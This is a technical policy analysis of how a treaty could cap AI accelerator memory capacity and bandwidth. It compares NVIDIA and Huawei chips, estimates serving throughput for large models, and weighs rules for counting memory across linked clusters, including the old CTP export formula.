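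A large service would gain less from extra memory capacity. Sixteen chips that each have an H100's capacity and read memory at the permitted 3.35 TB/s can run Llama 3.1 405B for 51 long conversations at once, generating about 2,160 tokens a second in total. More capacity would let each read of the weights serve more conversations, but the chips would still have to read 16.9 GB of cache for every token. Even with unlimited capacity, their output could not exceed about 3,170 tokens a second. Models with smaller caches would benefit more.

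With both caps in place, a chip that exceeds either limit is illegal, which rules out the nearly empty stacks, the silicon wafer and the 3 TB of slow memory. The best memory system either state can build is the H100's. Because memory limits decoding speed, the two states' chips are now about equal for decoding.

Arithmetic speed is still uncapped, and it is where the states differ most. Rubin's TPP of 140,000 is more than seventeen times the Ascend 950DT's 8,000. Huawei may not narrow this gap soon. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire notes that both Ascend 950 chips have a lower TPP than Huawei's existing 910C, and suggests that Chinese factories are struggling to make advanced processors at scale.

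A Rubin processor with an H100's memory would keep most of its speed. In the large multiplications of pre-training, a chip with an eight-way split does about 1,490 operations per byte at 16 bits. At that ratio the processor would run at full speed, four times that of an H100. At 8 bits, each number takes half as many bytes, so the chip does about 2,980 operations per byte. Memory would then limit the processor to 57% of its peak speed, which is still five times that of an H100 and ten times that of the trailing state's chip. Frequent rereading of the same numbers would reduce these gains.

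The trailing state would therefore have good reason to reject a treaty that capped only memory, even if the limits were identical for both sides. It would give up capacity and bandwidth to match its rival at running models, but its rival could still train new ones much faster. The leading state might object to a cap on bandwidth alone, which would cut its Rubin's 19.2 TB/s by more than four-fifths and its rival's 950DT's 4 TB/s by only a sixth.

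Adding a third cap, set at one H100-equivalent, would make the H100 roughly the best accelerator that the leading state could legally build. Existing texts cap only two quantities. MIRI's draft limits arithmetic and memory capacity, which already constrains SRAM chips because 28 of the modelled chips would use up the 16 H100-equivalents while holding only 14 GB in total. But the draft would still exempt sixteen chips with an H100's arithmetic speed, 80 GB each and Rubin's bandwidth, which would have nearly six times the memory bandwidth of sixteen H100s. The US rule of January 2026 limits arithmetic and memory bandwidth but not memory capacity.

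## Which quantity follows frontier capability better

How much these gaps matter depends on what the parties to a treaty mean by capability. They may worry about how capable a model a developer can train, how fast one copy can work, or how many copies can work at once. Arithmetic speed is a better guide to what a developer can train than memory capacity or bandwidth. Bandwidth is the best guide to how fast one copy works, but only up to a point. The number of copies follows capacity when each copy can be slow, and bandwidth when each has to be fast.

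No published study appears to have regressed a measure of AI capability on memory capacity or bandwidth. Such a study would be hard to do because developers seldom report which chips they used, as Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* describes. The evidence is therefore indirect. The comparisons of hardware and capability below are simple arithmetic on published figures, not results from the sources themselves.

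### Three meanings of capability

A model's ability depends heavily on how much arithmetic goes into training it, which is the number of chips times their speed times the length of the run. Memory needs grow more slowly. With five times as much arithmetic, a developer could train a model with 2.2 times as many parameters on 2.2 times as much text, but would need only about 2.2 times as much memory for its weights, gradients and optimiser state. Memory capacity sets a minimum size for the training cluster but doesn't show how long the cluster has been running. Memory bandwidth matters mainly in reinforcement learning.

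The speed of one copy of a model depends on memory bandwidth, because the chips must read the weights and cache for every token. Capacity matters only because the model has to fit in memory.

For the number of copies, a "copy" means one conversation or task in progress, since many of them can share a single set of weights. There are two limits:

copies ≤ (capacity − weights) ÷ cache per copy

copies ≤ (bandwidth ÷ speed per copy − weights) ÷ cache per copy

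The capacity limit is the number of caches that fit in memory beside the weights. The bandwidth limit is the number of caches the chips can read, along with the weights, in the time available for each token. The amount of data they can read in that time is the bandwidth divided by the required tokens per second. The lower limit applies, assuming that the chips read all the weights for each token and that their arithmetic keeps up.

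Sixteen H100s running Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits have enough memory for 51 conversations of 65,536 tokens each. If each conversation must run at 100 tokens a second, bandwidth limits the chips to seven conversations, because they can read only 536 GB in the time allowed for each token. At 20 tokens a second, they have enough bandwidth for 134 conversations, so capacity limits them to 51. The faster an owner needs each conversation to run, the more likely it is that bandwidth will be the limit.

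The two limits are equal when the required speed is the chip's bandwidth divided by its capacity, which is the number of times a second it can read its whole memory. That speed is 42 tokens a second for an H100, 67 for NVIDIA's Rubin and about 12 for Huawei's Ascend 950PR. A chatbot for human readers can run much slower than 42 tokens a second. A company running AI agents that write software has more reason to exceed that speed, because nobody needs to read every token and a faster agent finishes sooner.

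### How fast each quantity has grown

For many years, capacity and bandwidth grew at such similar rates that the trends could not show which one capability followed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023. Their 32-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, while capacity and bandwidth each doubled about every four. The memory estimates are uncertain, ranging from three to six years for capacity and three to five for bandwidth.

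Arithmetic speed outgrew memory by even more than these rates suggest, because chips also gained support for shorter number formats. According to Epoch AI, compared with its 32-bit speed, the H100 is about 15 times as fast at 16 bits and about 30 times as fast at 8 bits.

Memory capacity and bandwidth have since diverged. The table shows five of NVIDIA's leading chips, with multiples of the H100 in brackets. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* is the source for the B200's bandwidth and the 4-bit speeds used to calculate both Blackwell chips' TPP.

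| Chip | Year | Capacity | Bandwidth | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 15,840 |
| H200 | 2023 | 141 GB (1.8×) | 4.8 TB/s (1.4×) | 15,840 (1×) |
| B200 | 2024 | 180 GB (2.3×) | 8 TB/s (2.4×) | 36,000 (2.3×) |
| B300 | 2025 | 288 GB (3.6×) | 8 TB/s (2.4×) | 54,000 (3.4×) |
| Rubin | 2026 | 288 GB (3.6×) | 19.2 TB/s (5.7×) | 140,000 (8.8×) |

Up to the B300, capacity grew by about 53% a year and bandwidth by 34%. With Rubin included, capacity grew by 38% a year and bandwidth by 55%. The same method would therefore have identified capacity as the quantity keeping pace with AI in 2025, and bandwidth a year later. Five chips from one company are too few to settle the question.

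Worldwide totals have grown much faster than per-chip figures because companies keep buying more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, equal to about 21 million H100s, and that the total has grown 4.1-fold a year. Epoch AI multiplied each chip's quarterly shipments by its rated bandwidth. NVIDIA reports H100 and H200 sales together, so Epoch AI inferred the mix from press reports and company statements. The estimate leaves out smaller makers such as Groq and Cerebras.

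Total arithmetic speed has grown more slowly than total bandwidth, by about 3.3 times a year since 2022 according to Epoch AI. If the two series are comparable, the world's chips have gained roughly a quarter more bandwidth per unit of arithmetic each year, whereas in individual chips that ratio used to fall. This is partly because buyers moved from the H100 to the H200, which has more bandwidth but the same arithmetic speed. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two estimates may end at different dates.

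The Epoch AI Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one scale. Epoch AI finds that the best model's score rose by about 8 points a year until early 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. We might expect a useful hardware measure to start growing faster at about the same time.

None of the three quantities clearly tracked frontier capability. Juniewicz and You report in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the total arithmetic capacity of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. The main jump in memory per chip came after capability had accelerated. Epoch AI estimates that the H200, which has more memory than the H100, made up only about 5% of combined shipments of the two chips in the second quarter of 2024 and about 55% in the fourth. The mismatch is easier to explain for arithmetic,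 since developers could have needed a year or more to turn the chips bought in 2023 into better models.

Capacity, bandwidth, arithmetic speed and capability have all risen almost every year, so any one of them correlates strongly with any other. Timing matters because a simple correlation can't show which hardware quantity capability follows better. A convincing test would need cases in which one hardware quantity rose and the others didn't, and would then compare the models that developers built with each kind of hardware.

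Improvements in individual chips also account for only a minor part of the growth in frontier training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. TPP per chip rose by 72% a year from the H100 to Rubin. The remaining growth, nearly threefold a year, must have come from using more chips, running them for longer or using them more efficiently. Developers could still do all of these under a per-chip memory cap.

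### Model size and test scores

Model size is the most direct connection between capability and memory capacity. Developers of most closed frontier models do not disclose parameter counts, so the comparison has to rely on open-weight models. These are close enough to the frontier to be informative. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that they have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026.

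The largest open models have grown quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had a trillion parameters in 2025, and its successor K3 has 2.8 trillion. DeepSeek went from 671 billion in V3.2 to 1.6 trillion in V4-Pro. But although V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters as V3.2, its weights need only about 1.2 to 1.4 times as much memory, because DeepSeek stores most of them at 4 bits.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Flash beat the older V3.2 on most benchmarks despite having fewer than half as many parameters, so improvements in design and training can outweigh a large difference in size. Within the same generation, though, the larger V4-Pro did better than V4-Flash, especially in knowledge of facts. The parties could therefore use a capacity cap to roughly rank the models that one company could run in one year, but not to predict how capable next year's model of the same size would be.

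Falling prices also suggest that a fixed amount of memory supports more capability each year. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Chips improve far too slowly to explain even the lower figure, so most of the fall must come from smaller or better-designed models, better software and, perhaps, lower profit margins.

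### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

Some of the recent gain in capability comes from models that write long chains of intermediate steps, and from the reinforcement learning that teaches them to do so. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks and higher spending on compute contributed to the acceleration in its index since early 2024. It infers this from the timing and does not measure how much each contributed.

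Longer reasoning can also make up for a smaller model, as V4-Flash's results show. A developer under a capacity cap could therefore use more bandwidth and arithmetic to recover some of the lost reasoning ability, but not the larger model's factual knowledge.

An owner under a bandwidth cap can make the opposite exchange and use a larger model, which may need fewer steps. This is less attractive because a larger model usually reads more data per step, although a mixture-of-experts design reduces that amount.

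Demand is also moving towards work that uses many tokens. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long, multi-step agent tasks now dominate the traffic of companies that run models. In its benchmark for such tasks, contexts can reach a million tokens or more, and over 95% of the prompt text is already in the cache. Caching reduces the arithmetic needed for prefill, but the system still has to store the long cache and read it repeatedly. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

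Generating answers also affects what a developer can train with reinforcement learning. In the example of a developer with 160 H100s, generating answers and learning from them each took about 14 minutes a round. If reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of training, bandwidth becomes a better guide to a trained model's ability than it was when training was nearly all pre-training.

It is hard to say how far this has gone, because no public figures divide the gains of recent frontier models between pre-training, reinforcement learning and longer answers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models). These estimates help, but a total for training would still combine the decoding in reinforcement learning, where bandwidth matters most, with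 the large multiplications, where it matters least.

### Tests of speed and serving capacity

New chips with unusual memory give better evidence about the speed of one copy of a model. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, has about a fifth less memory than NVIDIA's GB300 (the B300 as sold in 72-chip systems) but nearly twice the bandwidth, at 15.4 TB/s. In tests on three open models, OpenAI reported that Jalapeño returned complete answers 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast as GB200 and GB300 systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU*. The result fits the expectation that speed follows bandwidth rather than capacity.

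The chips also differ in their processors and software, so this isn't a clean test. The main comparisons left out multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding that NVIDIA's customers commonly use. OpenAI presented the results itself, although SemiAnalysis says it ran the tests with OpenAI's engineers.

The relationship weakens for Groq's chips. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a rack of 256 of them with only 128 GB of SRAM but 40,000 TB/s of bandwidth. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the rack at 3,431 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, about four times as fast as the next-fastest public service. However, the rack handled one request at a time on a private connection, while its competitors were serving other customers.

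At 8 bits, this model's weights take up 31 GB, which the rack could in principle read more than a million times a second. The rack actually ran hundreds of times slower, so other delays were limiting its speed instead of bandwidth. Its small capacity is still a serious restriction, because a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits would need about 2,000 of these chips.

For the number of copies, Epoch AI has developed the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by arithmetic, memory and the links between chips (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT. Each request has 262,000 tokens in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. A cache of that length would take about 68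 GB for Llama 3.1 405B and 1.3 GB for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Li applies the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and finds that worldwide capacity for agent work grew by a factor of 4.6 between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while arithmetic speed at 8 bits grew by a factor of 2.6. iXBT gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth in agent capacity. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the capacity for agent work but only 50% of the arithmetic, so they served about 2.7 times as many requests per unit of arithmetic as all the other chips. A treaty that counted only arithmetic would not have accounted for this difference.

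Memory alone doesn't explain it either. One GB300 scores eight times as high as an H200 on the index, but has only twice the capacity and 1.7 times the bandwidth, which multiply to 3.4. Lower precision and fast links across 72 chips probably account for much of the rest. From GB300 to Rubin, the index rises by a factor of about 2.2. Capacity cannot be the cause, because it stays at 288 GB. Bandwidth could be, since it rises by a factor of 2.4, but arithmetic speed also more than doubles.

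The step from the B200 to the B300 comes closer to isolating capacity. Memory grew by half and bandwidth stayed the same, although 4-bit arithmetic speed also grew by half. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能* lists results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, for both generations:

| Model | Chips in each system | Gain in tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 8 | 20% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 8 | 20% |
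| GPT-OSS 120B | 72 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72 | 26% |

The newer chips' memory capacity and arithmetic throughput were higher by half, but their output was higher by only a fifth to a quarter. Part of that gain may have come from differences in how the servers were built and tuned, since some came from different companies. The small gain is what one would expect if the unchanged bandwidth was limiting the newer chips, though it doesn't rule out other bottlenecks.

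The older step from the H100 to the H200 added both memory capacity and bandwidth, and capacity accounted for more of the gain in the earlier calculation. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the investment firm Wing, misreads the H200's gain of up to 1.9 times as a test of adding bandwidth.

### Memory by company and country

If total memory determined national capability, countries with more memory should have better models or run more of them. There appears to be no public estimate of installed memory by country, so only part of this comparison is possible.

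The best data are about purchases and come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, which estimates how much of the world's HBM went into chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four companies used nearly all of it in the second half of 2025, and NVIDIA's share of the total rose from roughly 45% to over 75% over the two years. These companies design chips and sell many of them, so the figures do not show who ends up using the memory.

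The available country-level data measure arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. AI Frontiers estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled enough Samsung HBM before the December 2024 controls for about 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips, each with bandwidth comparable to an H100's. If Huawei built them all, they would have about 5.4 million TB/s of memory bandwidth, or 8% of the world total. China also has imported accelerators, so its share could be higher.

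These shares are too similar to show whether memory or arithmetic is the better guide. National totals also seem to be a poor guide to the best model a country can train. The United States has roughly seven times as much AI compute as China, yet Chinese companies made several of the leading open models, including DeepSeek's and Moonshot's, and the best open models are only about four months behind the closed frontier. A developer needs only enough hardware for one good training run, and Chinese developers may also rent chips abroad or learn from the outputs of American models. National totals should matter much more for how many copies of a model each country can run.

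Company figures have the same gap. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and that the world's stock of computing power tripled in 2025. Without knowing the mix of chips, nobody can convert OpenAI's growth into memory capacity or bandwidth.

### How analysts judge chips

Analysts who study export controls usually judge a chip by arithmetic and bandwidth together. McGuire argues that training needs both and that bandwidth is often more important for running models. But he regards total arithmetic as the best single measure of a country's overall chip production. IAPS also treats both as proxies for training ability. The calculations for pre-training support arithmetic as a measure much more strongly than bandwidth, but the growth of reinforcement learning makes judging chips by both more reasonable than it would have been a few years ago.

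McGuire describes memory bandwidth as the flow of information on and off the chip, and he says it matters partly because chips need to communicate. That argument applies to interconnect bandwidth, which a cap on memory bandwidth would not limit.

Other analysts focus on supply. AI Frontiers argues that a company limited to old HBM will make an inferior product however fast its processors are. Epoch AI says memory has been the main bottleneck in chip production since 2025 and expects it to remain so through 2027. The four American designers used only about 11% of the most advanced processor manufacturing capacity in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding makers of phones and computers, but they had no comparable reserve of HBM to bid for. Spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase.

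This is a strong reason to control HBM, but it supports a bandwidth cap less than it seems. Memory makers lack the factory space to produce enough of the memory layers that store data, and Tom's Hardware reports Micron's estimate that HBM takes about three times as much silicon as ordinary DDR5 memory for the same number of gigabytes. The HBM shortage is therefore largely a shortage of gigabytes of fast memory. The bottleneck also changes over time. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was the packaging that joins memory to processors, and Epoch AI expects advanced processor manufacturing to become a more serious constraint over the next few years. If negotiators chose the treaty's unit based on the current shortage, they might soon need a different one.

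Another position is that no single peak figure describes a chip well enough. McGuire's evidence supports this, even though he relies on peak figures. He cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, although it has about 80% of the TPP. Its memory bandwidth is comparable to the H100's, so neither TPP nor bandwidth would have predicted the result.

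Epoch AI's index models a whole workload, but its estimates are theoretical. iXBT reports that when the researchers checked the index on Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted output. The index also depends on the assumed length of the requests. Shorter contexts would make capacity less important, and longer prompts with less text already in the cache would make arithmetic speed more important. Parties to a treaty would have to agree on which work they wanted to limit before they could adopt such an index.

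## Adding up memory across a cluster

Most of the examples so far have treated sixteen H100s as a single 1,280 GB memory, but each chip reads the other chips' data over links much slower than its own memory. Even in NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 tightly linked chips, each chip reads its own memory at 8 TB/s but can receive data from the others at 0.9 TB/s at most.

The chips can still work as one memory if the software assigns each chip work that mostly uses data already stored on that chip. How well this works depends on the task and the links between the chips, so a treaty with a threshold for clusters has to specify how inspectors add up the chips' memory.

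### Splitting a model or copying it

An owner can split one model across all the chips, so each holds part of every layer. The owner can instead divide the chips into groups, put a complete copy of the model in each group and send different users to different copies.

When the owner splits a model, total capacity limits its size, because the weights and all the users' caches have to fit. When the owner makes copies, total capacity limits how many there can be:

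copies ≤ total capacity ÷ (weights + caches for one copy)

The number may be lower in practice, because each copy has to fit inside one group.

Total bandwidth limits the total decoding output in both cases:

total tokens per second ≤ total bandwidth ÷ average bytes read per token

The average is one user's cache plus that user's share of the weights. Copying raises the average because fewer users share each read of the weights. It also doesn't speed up a single conversation, since only one group of chips works on it. The LIMINAL study found that splitting makes a conversation faster until delays between chips outweigh the gain.

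Davies and colleagues estimated the output of systems of 8 and 128 of their baseline chips, with each system running as many conversations of about 128,000 tokens as fit in its memory. Multiplying the 8-chip system's output by sixteen lets us compare sixteen separate copies of the model with one copy split across the same 128 chips.

| Model | Sixteen systems of 8 chips | One system of 128 chips | Gain from linking |
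|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 24,000 tokens/s | 26,000 tokens/s | 1.1× |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,300 tokens/s | 16,000 tokens/s | 1.9× |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22,000 tokens/s | 112,000 tokens/s | 5× |

Linking chips hardly matters for the smallest model. DeepSeek-V3's weights fill more than four-fifths of eight chips' memory, so sixteen copies leave little room for conversations. Total memory is therefore a good guide to output only when each group of chips has much more memory than its model needs.

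### Three rules for adding

The easiest rule is a **simple sum** over all *n* chips, where *m* is the memory of each chip:

counted memory = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ

The cluster's total measures how much hardware the owner has. It is an upper limit on what the chips could do together if the owner linked them perfectly.

Inspectors could instead count only the **largest linked group**, meaning the largest set of chips with links fast enough to act as one memory:

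counted memory = the highest total for any one linked group

The total memory capacity of chips joined by fast links measures the largest model that the owner can split across them. Their total bandwidth measures how fast a single conversation could run.

A **connection-weighted sum** lies between the two. Chips in the largest group count in full, and every other chip counts according to its connection:

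counted memory = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

w = min(1, speed of the chip's link to the rest ÷ reference speed)

The reference speed is the speed at which the parties consider a chip fully connected. The result is a rough estimate of how much of the hardware the owner can use for one job. All three formulas also work for bandwidth, with terabytes per second in place of gigabytes.

### Eight groups of sixteen chips, or one system of 128

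Suppose one company has eight separate groups of sixteen H100s, and another has 128 H100s in one tightly linked system. Each company has 10,240 GB of memory and about 429 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Suppose also that the treaty sets the reference speed at 450 GB/s per chip, and that the links inside each group and inside the large system reach it.

| Rule | Eight groups of 16 | One system of 128 |
|---|---|---|
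| Simple sum | 10,240 GB, 429 TB/s | 10,240 GB, 429 TB/s |
| Largest linked group | 1,280 GB, 54 TB/s | 10,240 GB, 429 TB/s |
| Connection-weighted, no links between groups | 1,280 GB, 54 TB/s | 10,240 GB, 429 TB/s |
| Connection-weighted, 50 GB/s per chip between groups | 2,280 GB, 95 TB/s | 10,240 GB, 429 TB/s |

In the last row, each chip outside the largest group has a 400-gigabit network card, which carries 50 GB/s. That is a ninth of the reference speed, so the 112 chips in the other seven groups count as about 12.

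The two companies' hardware differs most for very large models. Kimi K3's weights take at least 1,400 GB at 4 bits, which is too much for any one of the eight groups, but the linked system could hold them with more than 8,000 GB to spare. A single group has enough memory to train a model of up to 80 billion parameters with Adam, compared with 640 billion for the linked system.

For a model that fits in one group, the difference is smaller. The company with eight groups could put a copy of Llama 3.1 405B in each. It could also use pipelining, which divides the model's layers among the groups in order, so that each token passes through the groups in turn. Davies and colleagues note that pipelining makes room for larger models and raises total output but doesn't speed up any one user's answers, because only one group at a time works on that user's token.

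The table compares these arrangements at 8 bits with conversations of 65,536 tokens. The last row is for one user with a short conversation. The figures assume the chips read memory at their full rated speed, and the linked system's speeds include the delays that Davies and colleagues assume.

| | Eight copies | One pipelined copy | One copy on the linked system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory used for weights | 3,240 GB | 405 GB | 405 GB |
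| Conversations held at once | 408 | 581 | 581 |
| Total output with memory full | 17,000 tokens/s | 19,000 tokens/s | 24,000 tokens/s |
| Fastest single conversation | 130 tokens/s | 130 tokens/s | 660 tokens/s |

The linked system is five times as fast for one user but produces only about 40% more in total. The largest-linked-group rule, which rates it at eight times the memory and bandwidth of its rival, would greatly exaggerate its advantage in total output. The simple sum would not reflect the difference in speed.

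Pipelining also needs little bandwidth between groups. For each token, one group passes the next a list of 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kB at 16 bits. At 19,000 tokens a second, that is about 5 gigabits a second, a fifth of the bandwidth at which MIRI's draft treats separate machines as one cluster. A company could therefore split a model too large for any one group across several, using links that might well not count under a rule based on the largest linked group. MIRI's draft would cover this case anyway, because the groups work together.

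### Two rack-scale systems

Manufacturers now sell rack-scale systems, which connect dozens or hundreds of accelerators with links fast enough for one model to run across all of them. NVIDIA lists the GB200 NVL72 with 13.4 TB of accelerator memory and 576 TB/s of memory bandwidth. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, each chip can send 900 GB/s to the others in the rack but connects to anything outside through a single 400-gigabit network card, which is eighteen times slower.

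Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 fills sixteen racks. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 384 Ascend 910 accelerators and 192 general-purpose processors on one network, in which any chip can communicate directly with any other. Each server holds eight accelerators. Communicating between servers rather than within one reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay.

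Each Ascend 910 has eight memory stacks. If each stack holds 16 GB, as the H100's do, the whole system has about 49 TB of memory. If each chip's bandwidth equals an H100's, which is about what McGuire reports for the 910C version, the system's total bandwidth is about 1,290 TB/s.

The table also includes a case where an owner has connected five of NVIDIA's racks through their network cards. The reference speed for NVIDIA's chips is 900 GB/s, and for Huawei's chips it is the speed of the system's own network.

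| Rule | One NVL72 | Five NVL72 racks | One CloudMatrix 384 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 13.4 TB, 576 TB/s | 67 TB, 2,880 TB/s | 49 TB, 1,290 TB/s |
| Largest linked group | 13.4 TB, 576 TB/s | 13.4 TB, 576 TB/s | 49 TB, 1,290 TB/s |
| Connection-weighted sum | 13.4 TB, 576 TB/s | 16.4 TB, 704 TB/s | 49 TB, 1,290 TB/s |

The simple sum puts the five NVIDIA racks ahead of Huawei's system, but the other two rules put them far behind. The simple sum is probably more accurate for running today's models. One NVL72 could hold nine copies of Kimi K3's 4-bit weights, so few owners would need to split a model across racks. Five racks running separate copies would also have more than twice the bandwidth of the CloudMatrix. The ranking could change for a training run that needs all the chips to exchange data constantly.

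Huawei doesn't use all 384 chips as one memory either. Zuo and colleagues divide the system into separate pools for prefill, decoding and caching. One of their arrangements spreads the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 over 320 processor dies, with one expert on each. Each Ascend 910 chip contains two dies, so this takes 160 chips.

Their measurements also show that total output falls when each user gets faster responses. With a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, or at least 20 tokens a second for each user, the system generated 1,943 tokens a second per chip. With a limit of 15 milliseconds, it generated only 538, although the hardware had the same total bandwidth.

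Chips can also work together over a slower network. According to Zuo and colleagues, DeepSeek serves its V3 and R1 models on NVIDIA H800s, which have 80 GB of memory each. For decoding, it spreads one model's experts over 144 chips in eighteen servers, connected by 400-gigabit InfiniBand, a standard data-centre network. Each chip averages 1,850 tokens a second, close to the best rate on Huawei's system, though the chips and test conditions differ.

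If inspectors counted only the links inside a server, DeepSeek's largest linked group would be eight chips with 640 GB of memory. That is less than the 671 GB the model's weights take up at 8 bits. The actual system has 11.5 TB and works as a unit.

### Double counting and shared pools

Linked chips can often read each other's memory. Suppose two H100s can, and a treaty requires the owner to report how much memory each chip can access. The owner would correctly report 160 GB for each, and an inspector who added the two figures would get 320 GB, twice what exists. On an NVL72, the same mistake would give 965 TB instead of 13.4 TB.

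Bandwidth raises a similar problem. When one chip reads another's memory, it uses bandwidth that the other chip could have used, so the traffic adds nothing to the cluster's total. The January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security lets exporters count such traffic only once for each chip. For a cluster, inspectors could count each memory stack once, at the speed its attached chip can read it.

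Adding up memory accelerator by accelerator works less well for memory that doesn't belong to any one accelerator. In the CloudMatrix, the ordinary memory of the 192 general-purpose processors forms a shared pool that stores model weights and the caches of earlier conversations. Every accelerator can read any part of the pool at about the same speed. A cap on each accelerator wouldn't cover this pool, and a cap on the cluster would have to count it separately.

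NVIDIA advertises the GB300 NVL72, the successor to the GB200 version, with 37 TB of "fast memory", of which 20 TB is accelerator memory and 17 TB is shared memory belonging to the rack's general-purpose processors. Counting the shared memory raises the rack's capacity by 85% but its memory bandwidth by only 2.4%, from 576 TB/s to 590. A capacity cap would therefore need a precise rule for shared memory, while a bandwidth cap could use a rough one.

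### Where a cluster ends

All three rules need a boundary when they apply to a cluster, but the simple sum needs only the outer one. A treaty that uses the simple sum can draw that boundary widely, as MIRI does by counting all the chips at one site. The *If Anyone Builds It* version of the definition lists the GB200 NVL72 and the CloudMatrix 384 as examples of covered clusters.

Under the other rules, the count also depends on cables and switches. NVIDIA says its fast links can connect up to 576 of these chips, the number in eight NVL72 racks. If an owner ran eight racks separately and later joined them with these links, the memory in the largest linked group would grow from 13.4 TB to 107 TB without any new chips. Inspectors would need to recheck the wiring periodically because it could change after an inspection.

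Slow links may not keep groups of chips from working together, either. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one. They warn that several sites with, for example, 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, and that a state violating an agreement would have good reason to scatter its hardware. If only the largest group counted, scattering the hardware would lower that state's measured total.

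To remedy this, Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the links themselves. Their example is a set of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but very little bandwidth to the outside, enough to send out a model's answers but too little for the gradients that training sites must exchange.

Training moves far more data than inference. At four bytes per token, the 17,000 tokens a second from the eight copies of Llama 3.1 405B amount to less than 0.1 MB/s. The gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB at 16 bits, so sending them once over a 1 MB/s link would take about 39 hours, whereas 128 H100s at full speed could process a million tokens of training text for that model in just over three seconds. A 1 MB/s limit would also stop the pipelined arrangement, which needs about 600 MB/s. Better training methods may reduce how much data the sites have to exchange, but they would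 have to reduce it by a very large factor to work within this limit.

With such limits in place, a physical barrier would bound the largest linked group. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build these limits with minor changes to existing technology and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. Inspectors would, however, need access to the site and would need to keep monitoring it.

A national total avoids the boundary problem but doesn't show how the memory is divided among systems. A country with 800 separate groups of sixteen H100s has the same total, 1,024,000 GB, as a country with 100 linked systems of 128. The two could run similar numbers of chatbots, but only the second has a system that could hold Kimi K3. A treaty meant to cover both mass deployment and the training of very large models would need both the national total and a limit on clusters.

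### The formula for composite theoretical performance

Governments have already tried a connection-weighted sum. From 1991 to 2006, the United States decided which computers needed an export licence partly by their composite theoretical performance (CTP), which exporters calculated like this:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

TP is the theoretical speed of each processor, numbered from the fastest. The fastest counted in full, and the speed of every other processor was multiplied by a discount factor, C. If the processors shared one memory, C was usually 0.75. If each had its own memory and data channels connected them, C was 0.75 for processors 2 to 32, 0.60 for 33 to 64, 0.45 for 65 to 256 and 0.30 for the rest. In many cases, the exporter then reduced C further for any processor whose channels carried less than 20 MB/s. Processors on a local office network didn't count toward the total.

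CTP measured arithmetic, but the same discounts could apply to memory. A linked system of 128 H100s would count as 72.25 chips, or 5,780 GB, and a group of 16 as 12.25 chips, or 980 GB. The 20 MB/s reference speed would be useless today, because one 400-gigabit network card carries 2,500 times as much. Treaty parties using a connection-weighted sum would have to keep updating the reference speed, and each update would change everyone's totals.

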